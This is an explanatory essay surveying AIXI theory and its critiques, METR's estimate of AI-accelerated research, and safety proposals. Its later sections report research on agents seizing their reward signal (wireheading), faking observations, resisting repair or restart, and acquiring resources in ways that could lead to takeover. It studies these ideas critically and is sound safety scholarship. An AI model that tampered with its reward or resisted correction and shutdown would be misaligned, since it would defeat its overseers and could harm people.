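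This is a plausible forecast of how people would behave, but it is much weaker as ethics, because there are reasons not to harm somebody even if they are easy to replace. A backup makes death less of a loss, but it doesn't help a copy that is suffering now. Hutter also believes that any sufficiently high intelligence is conscious, so by his own account these copies would have experiences. When Korb asked whether we can build an AI ethically, he was thinking mainly of the danger to people, but his question also applies to the danger to AIs that are easy to copy.

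### The ceiling and the human position

In Hutter's theory, no agent can score higher than AIXI, but this limit doesn't necessarily rule out an intelligence explosion. He first considers a world that contains only noughts and crosses. Perfect play is easy to learn there, and once an agent has learned it, extra speed can't make it play better. Perfect play also exists in chess, but finding it by searching every line to the end of the game takes far too much computing, so players can keep getting closer to it without reaching it.

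Whether progress toward a maximum level of intelligence counts as an explosion depends partly on the scale. Suppose perfect chess play has an intelligence $I$ of 1, and programs improve steadily from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999. On that scale, progress is slowing to a halt. Measured by $1/(1-I)$, the same programs score 10, 100 and 1,000, and the score goes to infinity as play approaches perfection. Hutter finds the original scale more natural for chess, but he adds that in a society of near-perfect agents, a tiny advantage might decide who survives.

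Reliability shows how that could be. An agent that gets each step of a job right 99% of the time will complete a 1,000-step job about once in 23,000 attempts. Raising its success rate per step to 99.999%, a difference of less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, would let it complete the job in 99 attempts out of 100.

So we can infer very little from the existence of a ceiling about how far machines can pass us, because nobody knows where humans are on the scale. Chess has a ceiling too, and knowing that didn't help anyone predict how badly computers would come to beat grandmasters. Legg and Hutter say it is hard to know how well a human would do in complex environments, and suggest that we might not score much higher than some learning algorithms. Hutter doubts that we are close to the top but says he can't rule it out.

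Another problem with reading the scale as a measure of power is that a machine could outdo us at everything in our world and gain almost nothing in its total score. This would happen if the shortest description of our world took 1,000 bits, because such a world has a weight of $2^{-1000}$, or about 1 in $10^{301}$. Legg and Hutter want this result for Deep Blue, which can only play chess, but the same result makes the scale less useful for predicting what will happen to the people in one particular world.

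### METR's estimate of the pace

We can measure how fast machines are improving and whether they are speeding up their own improvement. Some of the best evidence is in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. METR's staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and looked at internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees.

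METR's main estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at 1.9 times its pace between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

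This bears mainly on Hutter's distinction between speed and intelligence. He was thinking of minds that run faster while their methods stay the same. At Anthropic, AI speeds up the work of changing the methods, and the resulting models are more capable than their predecessors, although tasks with clear answers are a narrower test than Hutter's "wide range of environments". This process is also an early form of the loop Good described, with people still involved.

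Progress that used to take a year now takes about six months. This isn't yet an intelligence explosion, in which each gain would speed up the next. Good's loop would be under way if the next step took three months and the one after that six weeks, whereas progress would hold steady at twice its old pace if every step still took six months. A single estimate of the pace is consistent with either outcome, though Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Distinguishing the two will take repeated measurements, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

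## After 2012: objections to AIXI and what it implies for safety

Hutter has described AIXI as the most intelligent general agent "possible". In 2013 the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objected that an agent no computer can run isn't possible. If impossible methods count, he wrote, asking an infallible oracle would work even better. He preferred to call the theory an upper bound on performance, and asked how close a real system could get to it.

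### An ideal that nobody can build

In principle, ordinary programs can score as close to AIXI as anyone likes, as Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. A program could store the moves AIXI would make for the first few steps and then do anything, provided that later rewards count for less. If each step counts half as much as the one before, storing the moves for the first ten steps brings the program within 0.1% of AIXI's score. But the proof doesn't give engineers a way to build such a program, because nobody has a general way to work out AIXI's moves. If the agent could receive a million different observations at each step, a table covering every possible sequence of observations would also need about $10^{54}$ entries.

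Hutter's best reply is that he meant AIXI as a definition, not a design. In the abstract for a November 2025 talk, the University of Adelaide's *AIML Special Presentation*, he wrote that the theory "reduces all conceptual AI problems to pure computational questions". A definition of perfect chess helped programmers in the same way, long before any program played well.

A cleverer definition would not have avoided the problem, because no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) sets out the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument for this. For any computable predictor of zeros and ones, a computer can run the predictor at each step and write down a digit to which it gives a probability of no more than a half. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor will never learn its pattern.

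Sterkenburg accepts that Solomonoff's approach has a strong guarantee. If a mixture of all the computable predictors gives one of them a starting weight of 1/1,024, the mixture will never fall more than 10 bits behind that predictor on a standard measure of error, however long the data. But the mixture is not itself a method people could use, which is a problem if "universal" means as good as any method they could use. Sterkenburg also has reservations about using the theory to justify Occam's razor and about treating it as an ideal for machine learning. Hutter's reply still holds, since an ideal doesn't have to be attainable, but it assumes that AIXI is the right ideal.

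### How a bad prior traps the agent

Leike and Hutter attack that assumption. In pure prediction, a change of programming language costs only a fixed number of extra mistakes. They found that an agent which also has to act has no such protection. Here is their construction, with invented numbers:

1. Choose any computable policy, however poor. Suppose the agent has two levers and the policy is always to pull the left one, which pays 0.02 a step on a scale from 0 to 1. The right lever pays 1.
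2. Take AIXI's usual mixture of computable worlds and define one more world, which behaves exactly like the mixture for as long as the agent pulls the left lever. If the agent ever pulls the right one, this world pays nothing for ever. Leike and Hutter call that going to hell.
3. Make a new prior that gives the hell world 100 times the weight of the usual mixture. The new prior still counts as universal, because every computable world keeps some weight.
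4. Start the agent. While it pulls the left lever, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so nothing it sees can change their weights of about 99% and 1%.
5. Compare the levers. The left one is worth 0.02. The right one is worth nothing with a probability of 99% and at most 1 otherwise, so it is worth at most about 0.01.

The agent pulls the left lever forever. More experience doesn't help, because only trying the other lever could correct it, and it would do that only if the left one's expected reward fell to about 0.01. AIXI does learn to predict the results of the actions it takes, but that doesn't tell it what other actions would have brought. Leike (2016) adapted the proof to narrower classes of worlds in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, so the problem doesn't depend on letting the whole mixture count as one of the worlds.

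In a corollary titled "Some AIXIs are Stupid", Leike and Hutter show that an AIXI with a bad enough prior can score almost as low as any agent can when measured with an ordinary prior. It is just as easy to choose a machine for the measure that gives nearly the top score to an agent that does nothing. They conclude that AIXI is "a relative theory", although it may still serve as a gold standard.

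Hutter had once suggested excluding contrived machines by requiring a short translator to and from an agreed reference machine. But somebody has to choose the reference machine, as Häggström had also complained, and contrived machines can pass the test too easily. By Leike and Hutter's formula, the machine in this example needs only 7 extra bits to run ordinary programs, and a rule as simple as "pull the left lever" adds little to the translator in the other direction.

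Another remedy is to make the agent explore. At ANU, Tor Lattimore designed a version whose average reward approaches the best possible, whichever machine is used. This requires it to sometimes take actions it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous, which is undesirable in a powerful system.

This seems a more serious objection than Häggström's. If the prior is wrong, AIXI is the wrong thing to approximate, however close the approximation. In Hutter's favour, the trap is highly artificial, and nothing in the proof suggests that an ordinary programming language would produce one by accident, though no theorem rules it out.

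### When the agent prefers to die

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a different limitation. AIXI stands outside its world, so nothing in the world can interfere with the computation that chooses its actions. A real machine runs on hardware that people can damage or switch off, so how it would respond to that possibility matters a good deal for safety.

Safety was one of the subjects of the 2017 Melbourne panel, but Ford posted it without a summary, so the posting doesn't show what Hutter argued. Hutter's published work from the period includes a way to represent an agent's death.

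Some of the programs in AIXI's mixture stop producing output, so its probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than one. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the chance that it is about to die. Death has a value of 0 because a dead agent collects no more rewards.

Suppose an agent has ten steps left and can earn a reward of 0.6 at each. Carrying on is worth 6 and dying is worth 0, so it carries on. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes carrying on worth $10 \times (-0.4) = -4$, while dying is still worth 0, so the agent ends itself at the first opportunity. Subtracting a constant normally doesn't change the agent's choice, because every option loses the same amount, but here the value of death stays at 0. Death is therefore the worst possible outcome when rewards lie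 between 0 and 1, and the best when they lie between -1 and 0.

Martin and colleagues proved this for an agent that already knows its environment. AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is, and it comes to underestimate the danger. Suppose one possible world kills the agent half the time at each step, and another is safe but otherwise identical. Each step the agent survives doubles the odds in favour of the safe world, so after ten steps they have risen 1,024-fold. The agent can't learn from the evidence for the dangerous world, because that evidence would be its own death.

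Martin and colleagues suggest using negative rewards as a safety device. A weak agent that couldn't end itself would work to keep its losses small. Once it became capable enough to shut itself down, it would do so instead of improving itself further. Unlike Omohundro's chess robot, which had a reason to protect its off switch, this agent would want to use its own. The device also wouldn't depend on an explicit rule that a clever system could get round. They call the proposal tentative and admit that a suicidal agent would be a hazard in itself, partly because an agent that expected its engineers to restart it would have a motive to make sure they couldn't.

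### Taking control of the reward

An agent motivated to keep running may still be dangerous because of the goal that motivates it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an agent can never fully learn from reward what its designers meant. The agent may conclude that the sending of the reward itself pleased them, and "no observation can refute that". Acting on this conclusion is wireheading, in which an agent seizes control of its reward signal instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

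Suppose a supervisor types an hourly score between 0 and 1 into a warehouse robot's computer, and honest work earns 0.8. The robot assigns a 90% probability to the hypothesis that its reward depends on good work, and 10% to the hypothesis that it depends only on the number in the computer's memory. Both hypotheses fit everything it has seen. The robot could test them by writing a 1 into the memory itself, though it might lose an hour's reward. If the second hypothesis is right, it gains 0.2 in every later hour. With 10,000 hours to go, the expected gain is about $0.1 \times 0.2 \times 10{,}000 = 200$, and the robot risks losing at most 0.8.

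Michael Cohen, the lead author, defends the paper's six assumptions one at a time in a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. Some are much easier to deny than others:

1. *The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about its environment.* This is hard to deny for any agent worth worrying about.
2. *It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally.* Designers can deny this on purpose. Cohen has described a pessimistic agent that avoids the assumption, and another option is a quantilizer, which picks at random from a range of fairly good actions instead of always taking the best.
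3. *It has no strong bias against the idea that reward is just the physical signal.* A program that has only ever seen chess boards might well have such a bias. If the robot gave that idea a chance of one in a million, its expected gain would fall to 0.002 and the experiment wouldn't be worth making.
4. *The experiment is cheap.* This fails if the agent cares only about the near future. With ten hours left, the robot would expect to gain about 0.2 and might lose 0.8.
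5. *If we can't find a theoretical reason why the agent couldn't take control, it probably could.* Confinement might supply the reason. Cohen has a design in which the agent and its operator stay shut in together until the task ends.
6. *An advanced agent can beat a weaker opponent if winning is possible.* To deny this is more or less to deny that such agents will ever exist.

The last two assumptions explain why cheating would lead to catastrophe. An agent that controls its reward still has to protect it from people who want to fix the machine, and more energy and equipment always make the reward a little more secure. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes the danger as competition for energy, which could leave us with none for growing food. In an article republished by The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced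 agent of this kind "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

Cohen's essay puts the chance of survival at no more than 61%. Most of that comes from the chance that governments or other groups stop dangerous AI, and only 10 points from the chance that every such agent happens to break one of the argument's assumptions. These numbers are Cohen's own guesses, and the argument doesn't depend on them.

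The most disputed step is the claim that the agent pursues reward at all. Critics say that training with rewards shapes what a system does without making reward its goal. Cohen replies with the example of a system that has to master one unfamiliar video game after another, with fifty tries at each. To do well, it must work out where the points come from and pursue them. This is persuasive for the games, but Cohen's argument also requires the system to pursue reward in everything else it does. A system could know what earns reward and still act for other reasons, just as a doctor can know which treatments earn the highest fees and not prescribe for the money.

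*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, proposes a partial remedy. Its agent judges future plans by its present reward function, so it gains nothing by replacing that function with an easier one. Cohen objects that the agent could still fake the observations the function receives. He seems to be right, because a robot rewarded for a tidy room could satisfy its unaltered reward function by putting a photograph of one in front of its camera.

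### Hutter's views since 2024

In November 2024 Hutter gave a keynote called "ASI (artificial superintelligence) Safety via AIXI" at the Australian AI Safety Forum in Sydney. According to Gradient Institute's *Australian AI Safety Forum 2024*, the forum was the first of its kind and brought together researchers, policymakers and industry. Hutter argued that AIXI may be the only model of superintelligence precise enough to prove things about its safety. He recommended agents that care only about the current episode, agents that judge risky actions by the worst case and refer them to a human mentor, and agents with negative rewards that shut themselves down if they become too capable.

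Hutter also conjectured that an agent that had taken over its own reward would go on protecting itself and acquiring resources, instead of just triggering its reward and harming nobody. He invited students to prove or disprove this. The conjecture is more plausible for an agent that adds up rewards over a long future, since it would lose more if anyone took away its control of the reward. An agent that cared only about the next few minutes would have much less reason to protect itself or acquire resources.

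Another possible solution is to replace the reward with a utility function over whole histories of actions and observations, as Wyeth and Hutter (2025) do in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Some such functions leave the agent with no best policy. For example, if acting at step $t$ gave a utility of $1 - 1/t$, it would always be better to wait one more step. Wyeth and Hutter rule out such cases by requiring that what happens very late makes very little difference to the utility.

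They also say they know of no strong argument for reading AIXI's missing probability as a chance of death, which weakens the interpretation Hutter helped propose in 2016. They suggest treating it as ignorance and assuming the worst rewards available. Their example shows how much this could matter. One action safely gives a reward of 1. The other gives a reward of 2, but half the time it ends the interaction before giving any reward. The steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so always playing safe is worth 1. If the missing probability means death, always taking the risk is worth 2/3, and the agent plays safe. If it means ignorance, the agent assumes that when the interaction ends it will still get the lowest reward, 1, at that step and every later one. Always taking the risk is then worth 4/3, so the agent takes it, even though assuming the worst sounds more cautious.

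Cole Wyeth warns in the post *AIXI with general utility functions* that any safety application is a long way off and that a safe and useful utility function will be hard to write down. Both men spoke in November 2025 at the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, 'Mathematical Science of AI Safety'*. In the programme, another speaker, Vanessa Kosoy, objected that theories like AIXI base an agent's goals on its actions and perceptions, when alignment requires goals about objective reality. A utility function over observations has the same weakness, so the robot with the photograph would still be a problem.

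Hutter's book for general readers is much more cheerful. *Job-Less Utopia: Macroeconomics in the Age of AGI* (2026) makes the case for prosperity without labour in thirteen theses. Hutter expects machines that build more machines to push the cost of producing another unit of most things close to zero. He also thinks new jobs will no longer replace old ones as they have in the past. A reviewer complained that AI wrote nearly every sentence of the book, and Hutter credits Claude with turning his "clumsy English into professional language". The book's optimism is compatible with the 2022 warning only if people avoid building the kind of agent that the warning describes, because abundance would not help people much if the machines needed the energy for themselves.

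### From AIXI to trained models

Martin and colleagues caution that the agents people build may behave differently from the ideal ones in their theorems. One large difference, as Wyeth and Hutter point out, is that developers train frontier models mainly to predict the next piece of text, although rewards still play an important part. A model trained this way has learned habits that earned reward, rather than searching through possible worlds for the action with the highest expected reward. Those habits may or may not include pursuing reward for its own sake.

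The result about death carries over to trained systems in a modest form. If a player loses a point with every move and can't win, training will favour whatever ends the game soonest, even without AIXI's odd probabilities. But a chatbot in use usually receives no rewards, so we can infer little about whether it would resist being switched off from whether its training rewards were positive or negative.

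The left lever may be the closest parallel. Leike and Hutter note that Bayesian agents in general can fall into this trap, and trained models face a similar difficulty for a simpler reason. A model that never tries a strategy never gets rewarded for it, so further training with rewards can't strengthen it, however good it is.

The wireheading argument applies least to a model whose training has finished. Cohen accepts that an agent that has stopped learning can't run the experiment that would lead it to wirehead. He expects developers to give up this protection, because a system that keeps learning is more useful. The argument would apply much more directly to an agent that spent months in the world learning from its users' ratings. Cohen doesn't claim that merely human-level AI could take over by itself.
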